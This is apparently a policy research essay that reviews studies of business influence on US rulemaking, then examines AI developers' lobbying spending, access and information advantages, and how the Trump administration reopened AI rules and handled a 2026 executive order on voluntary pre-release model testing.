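The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. OMB can't formally make an agency change a rule, but agencies usually accept its suggestions. Its officials will meet anyone who asks to discuss a rule under review, and since 1993 they have had to log these meetings.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, compared the draft that each agency sent to OMB with the final rule. The agency had already dealt with the public comments before sending the draft, so later changes probably came from the review. Earlier researchers had used OMB's record of whether a rule changed, which counts even a corrected comma as a change. Haeder and Yackee instead used software that ignores such details and calculates the percentage of the text that changed.

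OMB reviewed 1,526 final rules between January 2005 and June 2011, and outsiders lobbied it on only 126 of them. The median change to the text of these rules was 11%, and the largest was 86%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change. Each additional meeting attended only by industry was associated with 2.3 percentage points more, but meetings attended only by public interest groups had no statistically significant association with change.

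That contrast is weaker than it sounds. The estimate for public interest groups was larger than the one for industry, at about five points per meeting, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Industry-only meetings were associated with more change, but these results are not evidence that OMB listened less to public interest groups when it met with them alone.

The software also couldn't tell whether a change made a rule stricter or looser. Haeder and Yackee give two examples where the direction is clear. After pharmaceutical groups lobbied OMB over a Food and Drug Administration rule, a widely used asthma drug got an extra year before the rule applied to it. The other example involves a union of judges who hear social security cases. The Social Security Administration had drafted a rule that would let it take over the scheduling of their hearings and would set a minimum number of cases a year.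 After the union met OMB, the scheduling plan became a three-year pilot and the minimum was removed.

Haeder and Yackee adjusted their estimates for the fact that groups choose which rules to lobby on, but this doesn't account for why twenty groups lobbied on one rule and only one on another. An unsettled rule might attract more lobbyists and also need more redrafting, so the two could rise together even if the lobbying had no effect. They accept that the link they found may not be causal. But they studied only the last stage of review, and any concessions lobbyists won earlier would already have been in the draft, so they describe their estimate as a floor on the influence of lobbying at OMB.

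### From first contact to later amendments

*Rulemaking in the Shade* covers every stage of a rule, including what happens after the agency finishes it. Wagner and colleagues examined 90 EPA rules, issued from 1994 to 2009, that limit toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building or coke ovens. They counted the contacts and comments listed in the public file for each rule.

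| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Public comments, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Average share of public comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |
| Final rules challenged by petition or lawsuit | 9 alone, 7 jointly | 4 alone, 7 jointly |

Wagner and colleagues put the ratio of industry's informal contacts with EPA to campaigners' at 170 to one, though their reported averages give about 120 to one. On either figure, campaigners were almost absent while EPA was drafting. One reason is that EPA needed information that only the companies had, such as how well a filter worked in a real plant. Some companies offered much more than information. An official at one of them said the company spent about nine months turning its internal operating practices into a 300-page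 draft regulation, which it gave EPA before the agency had started its own process. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact".

Once a proposal was public, commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes in response to 13. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The more comments industry sent, the more often EPA weakened the rule.

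These figures are rougher than the counts of contacts. EPA's explanations rarely named the commenter, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry was behind every change that weakened a rule. Their coders often disagreed, especially about changes that favoured public interest groups, and they couldn't reliably tell large changes from small ones. The researchers also consider whether EPA, expecting pressure from industry, proposed stricter rules than it wanted. If it did, some of the weakening only brought the rules back to what EPA had wanted from the start.

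In preliminary results, EPA was more inclined to weaken rules in response to industry comments under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush, so a friendly administration doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Publicity may matter more. Only 12 of the 90 rules got any coverage in major newspapers, and public interest groups sent an average of about ten comments on each of those and fewer than two on each of the others. But most of the articles appeared after the comment period had closed, so the groups' involvement may have attracted the coverage instead of the other way round.

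EPA later changed about 70% of the rules, an average of five times each, mostly without inviting comments. There is little evidence that this was a further win for industry. About 13% of the revisions were stays, exemptions or extensions, which presumably suited the companies. For most of the others, the file doesn't show who wanted the change, a problem that also affects the later counts in *Dynamic Rulemaking*. Petitions and lawsuits can't account for most of these revisions either, since the researchers found petitions or lawsuits for only 20 of the 90 rules.

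Public interest groups had their main success before any of this. EPA issued 73% of the rules under a court-ordered deadline, after someone had sued it for missing the date that Congress set. Wagner and colleagues did not check who brought these suits, but based on other research they expected that it was nearly always public interest groups. Such a suit is cheap and almost certain to succeed, because the court only has to decide whether the agency had a deadline and missed it. Winning was also well worth it, because large industrial sources had been effectively free of limits on toxic air pollution before 1990, so almost any rule was an improvement.

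So campaigners seem to have had a large say in when the rules appeared, and industry in what they contained. Pressure to act quickly may even have increased industry's influence, because a rushed agency depends more on companies for technical information. According to a Jotwell review of the study, campaigners might have no way to influence the process if they lost access to the courts.

### Most comments don't change the text

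Several newer studies make it doubtful, at least for public comments, that business usually gets its way once it has the agency's attention, although the evidence discussed so far could suggest that it does.

Alexander Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary of the results, about two-thirds of the citations to comments in agencies' explanations of their rules came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies are preparing for court. A judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so officials carefully answer the objections of anyone likely to sue, and then do what they had planned.

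This is good evidence against treating a citation as a concession, but weaker evidence that business lacks influence. About a third of the citations came with a change, a respectable rate for any kind of lobbying, and a company that liked the proposal would have been satisfied with no change.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people respond to proposed rules, includes a similar test. A language model compared the texts in 1,000 cases where a comment dealt with a provision that the agency later changed or added. The final rule adopted wording from the comment in 13.8% of cases and met the commenter's concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8%. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the remaining 35%, the comment and the provision shared a topic, but there was no sign of influence. So even when a provision changed, most of the comments about it had no visible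 influence on the change.

Fan and Yao extracted 12,243 individual duties, such as deadlines and reporting requirements, from proposed EPA rules and checked which ones changed in the final version. EPA revised 69% of the duties that at least five commenters had discussed, and 51.5% of the rest. But when Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests controversial rules attract both more comments and more revision, without one necessarily causing the other. Most of the revisions were to duties that no commenter had mentioned.

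More than half of all comments to EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit theirs. Fan and Yao recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments, a small part of the roughly 70,000 comments they analysed, so trade associations had probably commented on some of the duties that nobody appears to have mentioned. They also had to guess from a comment's title whether it came from an organisation, and they didn't separate companies from campaign groups, so their results can't establish how much business in particular achieves.

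### Why influence is hard to measure

Nearly all of these researchers compare what a group asked for with what it got. This method can exaggerate influence, because groups tend to lobby where they expect to win. If an agency privately intends to soften ten of its fifty rules and a trade association writes only about those ten, lobbying will correlate perfectly with softening even though the letters changed nothing. Outsiders lobbied OMB on only 8% of the rules it reviewed, and Haeder and Yackee admit that two explanations are equally plausible. Groups may think that lobbying OMB is pointless, or they may save their effort for the rules on which they can succeed.

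Coincidence is another problem, because agencies change so much of what they propose that a group asking for many changes will get some of them whatever officials think of its arguments. Leahey's main result is the title of the paper, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, which argues that researchers should track individual commands rather than whole documents.

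The same method can also miss influence. If EPA had copied its proposal from the company's 300-page draft, comparing the proposed and final rules would show no concession to industry, because the proposal would already have contained it. Wagner and colleagues had no earlier version to compare with, because companies got involved before EPA wrote its first draft. Counting changes also makes lobbying that successfully preserves a loophole look like a failure. And if a phone call persuades officials not to open a question, there may be no notice, comment or draft to study. EPA wasn't obliged to log its early contacts on the air pollution rules, and other agencies may not have logged theirs.

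Studies of public comments are likely to understate business's overall influence because they start after the drafting stage, while studies that credit a group with every change it wanted are likely to overstate it. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out. Researchers can seldom get the evidence that would settle the question, such as a draft from before the lobbying began.

### When business has the most influence

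Business influence seems to be strongest while officials are still drafting technical rules that they can't write without companies' help. This conclusion combines the findings of two studies. At the transport agencies, private contact was associated with success no matter who made it, and state governments used it more than companies did. At EPA, industry was almost the only group in contact with officials during drafting. If access helps whoever has it, companies gain the most where nobody else has it, even if officials aren't biased in their favour.

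A lack of opposition seems to help businesses at later stages too. Haeder and Yackee found more change when OMB heard only from industry, and EPA weakened its air pollution rules most often when industry sent the most comments, usually when few others commented. It is less clear whether businesses have more influence than other groups that take part. The Yackees' study of comments suggests that they do, but the OMB data aren't enough to tell.

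Business seems to have much less power over whether a rule exists than over its content. Industry was in constant contact with EPA about the air pollution standards, but EPA still issued 90 of them, most on a timetable set by a court. Industry apparently won many deletions and adjustments, though nobody has measured their combined effect.

For AI, these findings suggest watching the technical provisions that officials can't draft without a developer's help and that few other people follow. The findings are less useful for understanding a well-publicised fight in a legislature, because none of these researchers studied one.

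## What advantages do AI developers have over workers and the public?

Business seems to have the most influence where nobody else takes part. It therefore matters who has the money, contacts, information and staff to keep taking part, for years, in revising AI rules.

### Money

Organisations that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up these reports for 11 large technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. Together they spent $41.8 million from January to June 2026, 10% more than in the same months of 2025. The largest AI companies spent the following in the second quarter:

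| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia (which makes AI chips) | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

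These totals overstate what the biggest companies spend on AI rules because, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out, the companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and many other issues. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work alone in 2025, a record, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

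The companies that work mainly on AI are catching up. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals for these three companies are well above Issue One's, so comparing its figure with those in the table would not give a reliable measure of growth.

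Unions, consumer groups and AI safety organisations file the same reports, but nobody seems to have added up what they spend on AI. The total would be hard to calculate because a union's report also covers matters such as wages and pensions, and the reports don't divide spending by topic. These groups probably spend much less than the developers, but the size of the gap is unknown.

Figures for Brussels are even less specific. Campaigners quoted in AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) report record lobbying by big companies, but this includes the energy and chemicals industries as well as technology, so it doesn't show how much AI developers spend there.

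Election spending is easier to compare, because both sides of the argument over AI regulation have super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

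More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent nearly twice as much in this race. This is hard to reconcile with a remark in POGO's report that all of the money was on the side of no regulation, made by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group.

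However, much of that side's money also comes from a developer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. So the most expensive fight over AI regulation was largely between two groups of AI companies and their investors. Neither group exists to represent workers, although someone worried about losing a job to AI could side with one of them.

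### Access and staff time

The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 of them. Many of the lobbyists presumably work on other subjects, but a company with that many can assign someone to any AI proposal that matters to it. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. A campaign group with two or three policy staff has to ignore most of these bills, and may not learn that one matters until its wording is settled.

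The companies also have access to the officials who write and revise rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter, and that their topics included AI safety standards. Some executives also have a formal role. Issue One lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Andreessen as members of a White House advisory council on AI.

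On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives and President Trump signed an accord on the safety of the most advanced models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several voluntary measures that month. Meanwhile, binding safeguards stalled in Congress, where Republican senators blocked moves to fast-track two AI safety bills. The accord shows that the executives could negotiate with the president in person, which few unions or campaign groups could expect to do, but it isn't evidence that they influenced the senators' decision.

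This kind of access didn't begin with the Trump administration. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach argues that the accounts of AI given at the hearings made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. If senators believe an option is impossible, nobody has to vote it down, which is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by nondecision-making.

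Six hearings before one subcommittee are a small sample, and Leach, a critic of the industry, is interpreting what the testimony did. Witnesses from the industry also don't necessarily speak for it. One of the hearings was devoted to the perspectives of insiders, who may be critical of the industry themselves.

### Which channels the experts named

The 2024 interviews by Wei and colleagues appear to be the first attempt to map how the industry influences American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy (which includes lobbying) in 13, academic capture (influence over researchers) in 10, and the management of information in nine. The industry's status and its influence over the media each came up in seven. The experts worried most about having no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others.

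Interviews are one of the few ways to learn about influence that leaves no record. But the ranking of the channels is rough, since only two interviews separate agenda-setting from advocacy. The experts may also agree partly because they have probably read many of the same articles. And they spoke before the industry's big campaign funds existed and before governments began to reopen their AI rules.

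Researchers and watchdogs have since measured some of these channels, including lobbying, congressional testimony and the evidence that companies send to agencies. Nobody seems to have measured agenda-setting, the channel that experts name most often. To do so, a researcher would need a list of the questions that officials could have taken up, as well as those they did, and no agency keeps such a list.

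### The evidence in public comments

In the most detailed new study, Tran and colleagues looked for signs of "information capture" in public comments on AI. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses this term for cases where well-resourced groups gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

The researchers searched the US government's official journal for AI-related terms and chose 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. Each had to be closely related to AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without readable text. That left 2,664 substantive comments. Businesses submitted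 709 of them, more than any other group.

A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. On comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found more than 80% of the citations, and at least 80% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted about 26,500 cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length, repeated comments from the same organisation, and differences in how many citations each docket attracts.

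A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how the other groups compared at equal length.

| Commenter | All sources, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | about 8 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | more than 3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | more than 5 times (a rough estimate) |
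| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | no clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Companies' comments contained less evidence than other people's, and most of what they cited was websites. If companies were using comments to bury regulators in technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence, so Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. They stress "alone" because the industry also has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

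Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as an earlier study had found of the food industry, but this turned out to be wrong. More than half of the organisations cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, against 16% for businesses. Tran and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that business commenters refer to their own research most often, which these figures don't support. However, nearly two-thirds of the businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, which hadn't yet been peer reviewed.

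The study is convincing on what the comments cite, but it does not show that companies lack an information advantage. Wagner's theory is partly about volume, which a comparison at equal length leaves out. Citations are also a poor measure of how useful a comment is to an official. A developer's comment describing what went wrong in its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still be more useful than one with twenty references. EPA officials needed this kind of unpublished knowledge from factories when they wrote the air pollution rules.

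The business category also includes every kind of company, so the figures for AI developers could be quite different. It leaves out the trade associations that represent those companies, and these associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write from experience while their associations supply the legal argument. The associations did not differ significantly from civil society groups in total citations. An industry that comments through both its companies and its associations may have all the evidence it needs.

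Tran and colleagues included only dockets that led to a government response, so they left out any request for comments that an agency quietly abandoned. This omission matters especially for agenda-setting, because those are the cases in which somebody may have blocked a question. The study also doesn't cover private contacts, and it couldn't test whether the citations affected officials, since many of the dockets haven't yet produced a rule.

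### The comments that the study left out

Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the short comments that the researchers excluded, or about 61% of all comments in the 40 dockets. The results therefore leave out most of the public's contribution. Excluding short comments was reasonable in a study of citations, since they seldom cite anything.

The researchers cite two versions of a letter from a letter-writing campaign, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from a small-business owner with clients in entertainment. Both wrote that they had been able to support their families until recently. They objected to what they described as AI companies' demand for special exemptions from copyright law, and said the companies had trained their systems on people's work without consent or payment.

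Affected workers did take part in large numbers, but in a form that officials tend to discount. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and research finding that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. An animator knows first-hand whether work has become scarcer, but turning that knowledge into data an agency can use takes someone with time and training, such as a union researcher. Most people who wrote to these dockets probably had no such help. The letter was also a reaction to something developers had already asked for, so even if many people sent it, the debate would still be about the developers' request.

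### An industry that grows while officials learn

These advantages may also grow over time. If Callander is right that an industry gains political strength while officials are still learning, officials will know more when they review an early rule, but the industry will have had several more years to organise. This is a reason to expect developers to do better when a rule is revised than when it was first made.

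The lobbying figures fit this so far. According to Issue One, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. POGO finds that the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

But money is only one of the ingredients of political power that Callander lists, and the industry has little of another, public sympathy. Sledge found that by late October 2026, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the groups were avoiding these races because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. That unpopularity may hurt the industry in a public fight over a well-known law, but it probably matters less when an agency revises a technical standard that few voters have heard of.

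Callander also warns that developers may know more than officials about the harm their systems could do. In earlier work with Li, he found that policymakers struggle to get this information from companies that hope to profit from the technology, and that it gets harder as the market becomes more competitive. Yet he hopes that if the industry splits politically, rival companies will reveal what they know through their lobbying. He doesn't explain how this hope fits with the earlier finding, but perhaps a company will disclose the risks of a rival's approach and not those of its own. Officials would then learn most about the issues on which developers disagree and least about any risk they all share.

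### Why regulators need developers, and what that costs

Agencies have good reason to listen closely to developers. For example, an agency reviewing a duty to test models for dangerous abilities needs to know what the tests can detect, how long they take and how often they give a false alarm. Developers run such tests and have the results. An agency that refused to talk to them might keep a test that no longer detects anything, or demand one that nobody can carry out. Some developers also want more oversight than the law requires, so they won't always advise an agency to loosen its rules.

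Critics reply that this dependence is the industry's main advantage, since a company that supplies the facts can choose which ones to supply. Outside researchers can only partly correct for this. Tran and colleagues cite work arguing that AI companies control much of the data and computing power that researchers need and also fund academic research. They also cite Yew and Judge, who show that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. Leach points to Schneider's related argument that the industry gains influence if people believe that only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it.

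AI developers have a near-monopoly only on unpublished facts about their own systems, such as the results of internal tests, near misses and the true cost of complying with a rule. Officials can get published research from universities, which cite far more of it than companies do. They can also ask employees how an AI system has changed their work, which the employees are likely to know more about than the developer.

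A review of a safety rule depends heavily on what developers know about the rule's burdens and benefits, and they have uneven reasons to share it. If a required test takes six months and has never found a problem, the developer will want officials to know, and they may well reopen the requirement. If the test has found a serious problem, the developer has much less reason to volunteer that, even though it would be the best argument for keeping the test. Unless another rule forces the developer to disclose such findings, officials will hear more about the burdens a rule imposes than about the harm it prevents.

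## How did the US federal government choose which AI rules to reopen?

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Republicans and the industry saw the order as an overreach. Donald Trump campaigned on repealing it. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of federal AI statutes.

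### Revoke first, review afterwards

Three days later, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigned the review to the president's science adviser, the national security adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto. They had to identify any action that was or might be an obstacle to a new policy of "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption until they had done so. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

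Earlier presidents' reviews also looked mainly for burdens, but this one set a lower threshold, since an action only had to be a possible obstacle. Officials who wanted to save a safety measure could have argued that it served national security or "human flourishing", which are among the policy's stated purposes. But they would have had to persuade three White House officials, and the order gave the public no part in the process. Trump had already scrapped the duty to report safety tests by then, so nobody had to weigh the burden of reporting against the information it provided.

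### A request for obstacles

The January order also called for an action plan, which the White House issued on 23 July 2025. As the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts, the plan directed that office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations "hinder AI innovation or adoption", and to work with agencies on "appropriate action". The office published its request on 26 September and accepted replies until 27 October. It wanted to hear about federal laws, rules, guidance and even forms that "unnecessarily hinder" the development, deployment and adoption of AI. In short, it asked:

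- which AI activities federal rules are holding back
- which rules are responsible, with legal citations
- which waivers, exemptions and similar tools agencies could use more
- what changes would make AI lawful where a rule is fundamentally incompatible with it, "while preserving regulatory objectives"
- what guidance would help where nobody is sure how a rule applies
- whether organisational problems, such as untrained staff, get in the way

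Suppose a nurses' union thinks hospitals are adopting diagnostic AI with too little checking. None of the office's six questions is about missing protections. The union could respond to the question about guidance by requesting a clearer standard, or it could argue that some hindrances are necessary, since the office asked only about unnecessary ones. Either way, it would be clarifying or defending an existing rule. A company that wants a waiver, however, can answer the third question directly.

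Besides paperwork, the request covered assumptions in existing rules that the office thought might not suit AI, including that a person will supervise a process, that someone can trace and explain a decision, and that legal responsibility rests with humans. It gave medical devices and vehicle safety as examples. Some of these rules probably need revising. For instance, approval procedures designed for a device that rarely changes work poorly for software its maker updates continuously. But rules about human supervision and explanation also protect patients and passengers, and the office mainly asked for evidence of what they obstruct.

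The office wrote that the benefits of AI can't come "through complete de-regulation" and that suitable rules help people trust the technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, quoted that passage in its response, *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*. EPIC rejected the premise that existing laws hinder AI, criticized the office for not asking which rules people need, and urged it to withdraw the request. It accepted that many laws predate modern AI but concluded that people therefore need more protection. It also argued that loosening rules now would punish companies that had spent money to comply.

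EPIC is right about the questions, but it goes too far in claiming that a focus on deregulation benefits only large corporations. A small clinic or a start-up may also gain from a clearer rule. EPIC's reply also shows how hard it is to answer questions one rejects. The office wanted citations to particular rules, but EPIC wrote about harms such as biased decisions on housing and jobs without naming a regulation it wanted strengthened, so an official sorting the replies by rule couldn't have matched it to one. The office had also announced that it wouldn't respond to individual submissions. EPIC had no right to a reason, which an agency normally has to give when it turns down a rulemaking petition.

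It is unclear how much effect the replies to the request had. In a December 2025 order, Trump credited his administration with "updating existing Federal regulatory frameworks to remove barriers" to AI. The order doesn't name an updated rule or mention the request, so his claim isn't evidence that the replies had an effect.

### Which state laws count as "onerous"

According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, the one active role the Action Plan gave states was to quickly retrain workers displaced or affected by AI. Many states had already passed AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework", although Congress hadn't passed one.

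The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" state laws. If a state's law was listed, a new Justice Department task force could sue over it, the state would lose part of its federal broadband money, and other agencies could make grants conditional on the state not enforcing it. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) describes the planned list as a "road map" for the task force.

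Whoever wrote the list would therefore decide which state laws the federal government attacked. The department had to consult four White House officials, including the special adviser for AI and crypto. The order gave no role to the states, the public, the people the laws protect or developers. The department had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. It could also name state laws that promote innovation, but Trump didn't ask it to name laws that prevent harm.

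Trump also asked for a draft federal law to pre-empt conflicting state laws, but exempted some subjects in advance, including child safety and a state's own use of AI. The exemptions don't mention employment. More subjects could be added later, but as written, the exemptions would protect a state law on chatbots for children but not one on AI in hiring.

Outsiders still had access to the process. Several members of Congress told the department what they thought it should consider, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. Semafor later reported that the White House had given OpenAI permission to push for state-level regulation despite the order. If that is correct, a developer could get an informal exception to a policy meant to discourage states from regulating.

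The order achieved less than its wording suggests. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the Commerce Department's list and the Federal Trade Commission's guidance, both due on 11 March, still hadn't appeared. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June states were increasingly regulating AI, including how employers use it and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. State lawmakers had become less ambitious, particularly about holding developers responsible for biased systems, but Levy attributes this to governors who had blocked earlier bills as too hard on the industry.

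The December order singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." Colorado then repealed the ban, but it stayed on the federal agenda. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned it.

### The order that Trump didn't sign in May

Up to this point, the White House had asked only which rules to remove. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software, and officials began drafting a safety measure. *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's account, describes weeks of discussion with "extensive input from tech industry leaders". Under the draft, developers could give agencies access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, so the agencies could test for dangerous abilities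 and prepare defences. Participation was voluntary, and one clause ruled out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on Thursday 21 May. It called the event off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) gave the first detailed account in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Sacks is a venture capitalist who had been the special adviser for AI and crypto until late March. Officials had briefed him that week and thought he supported the order. He began raising concerns on Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday morning, "unbeknownst to anybody" "and derailed it", according to a senior White House official. Sacks didn't respond to their request for comment.

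Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory in practice or under a later president. He also thought reviews could delay minor model updates. The officials who had drafted the order replied that it didn't cover minor updates and wouldn't bind a later president. The second reply is correct but doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a future president might find it easier to make an existing process compulsory than to build one.

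Other executives' role is less certain. Semafor's sources said that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop AI models, helped persuade the White House to postpone the signing, with support from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied it, saying that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and "didn't know what was in the order". The Post's timeline partly supports him. It puts the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters that morning about the postponement. If that timeline is right, the calls may have reinforced the decision but can't have caused it.

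Trump said he delayed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. He later said it "could have been a blocker". Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't come at short notice. That might explain the delay, but not why Trump objected to the text or why the text then changed.

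Most of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom had spent weeks on the draft and had reason to blame an outsider for its collapse. Still, several news organisations independently reported that Sacks was central to the collapse. Trump's account doesn't contradict them, since Sacks may have just given him reasons to dislike the order.

### Was it agenda blocking?

The White House had already taken up voluntary vetting, drafted an order and invited guests, so the calls interfered with a decision on an issue that was already on the agenda. They only briefly delayed that decision. Trump signed an order with the same title on 2 June, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called its text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft.

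The Federal Register published the final version as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares it with the draft and finds only two notable differences, in how long the government has access and in the Commerce Department's role.

| | May draft | What people had pressed for | Signed order |
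|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model | Up to 90 days | Industry officials: 14 days | Up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models qualify | National Security Agency | Industry officials: intelligence agencies in the lead | Director of the National Security Agency |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Sacks and a White House economic official: rule it out | Ruled out |
| Commerce Department's role | Consulted directly through its standards institute | The department: keep its lead in testing models | Consulted through the commerce secretary |

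A former counsel to Vice President Vance, now at BGR, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* instead takes the outcome as a sign that people who want AI to develop as fast as possible still dominate the administration. The former counsel is right about what changed after the phone calls, but CSIS has the better case about the order as a whole, because the order doesn't compel developers to do anything.

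Mandatory vetting is the better candidate for agenda blocking, since people were clearly already calling for it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had written to the president that week asking for the government to test and approve powerful models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the one for approving drugs. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters wanted government safety tests before release. Yet the draft that reached Trump excluded licensing altogether.

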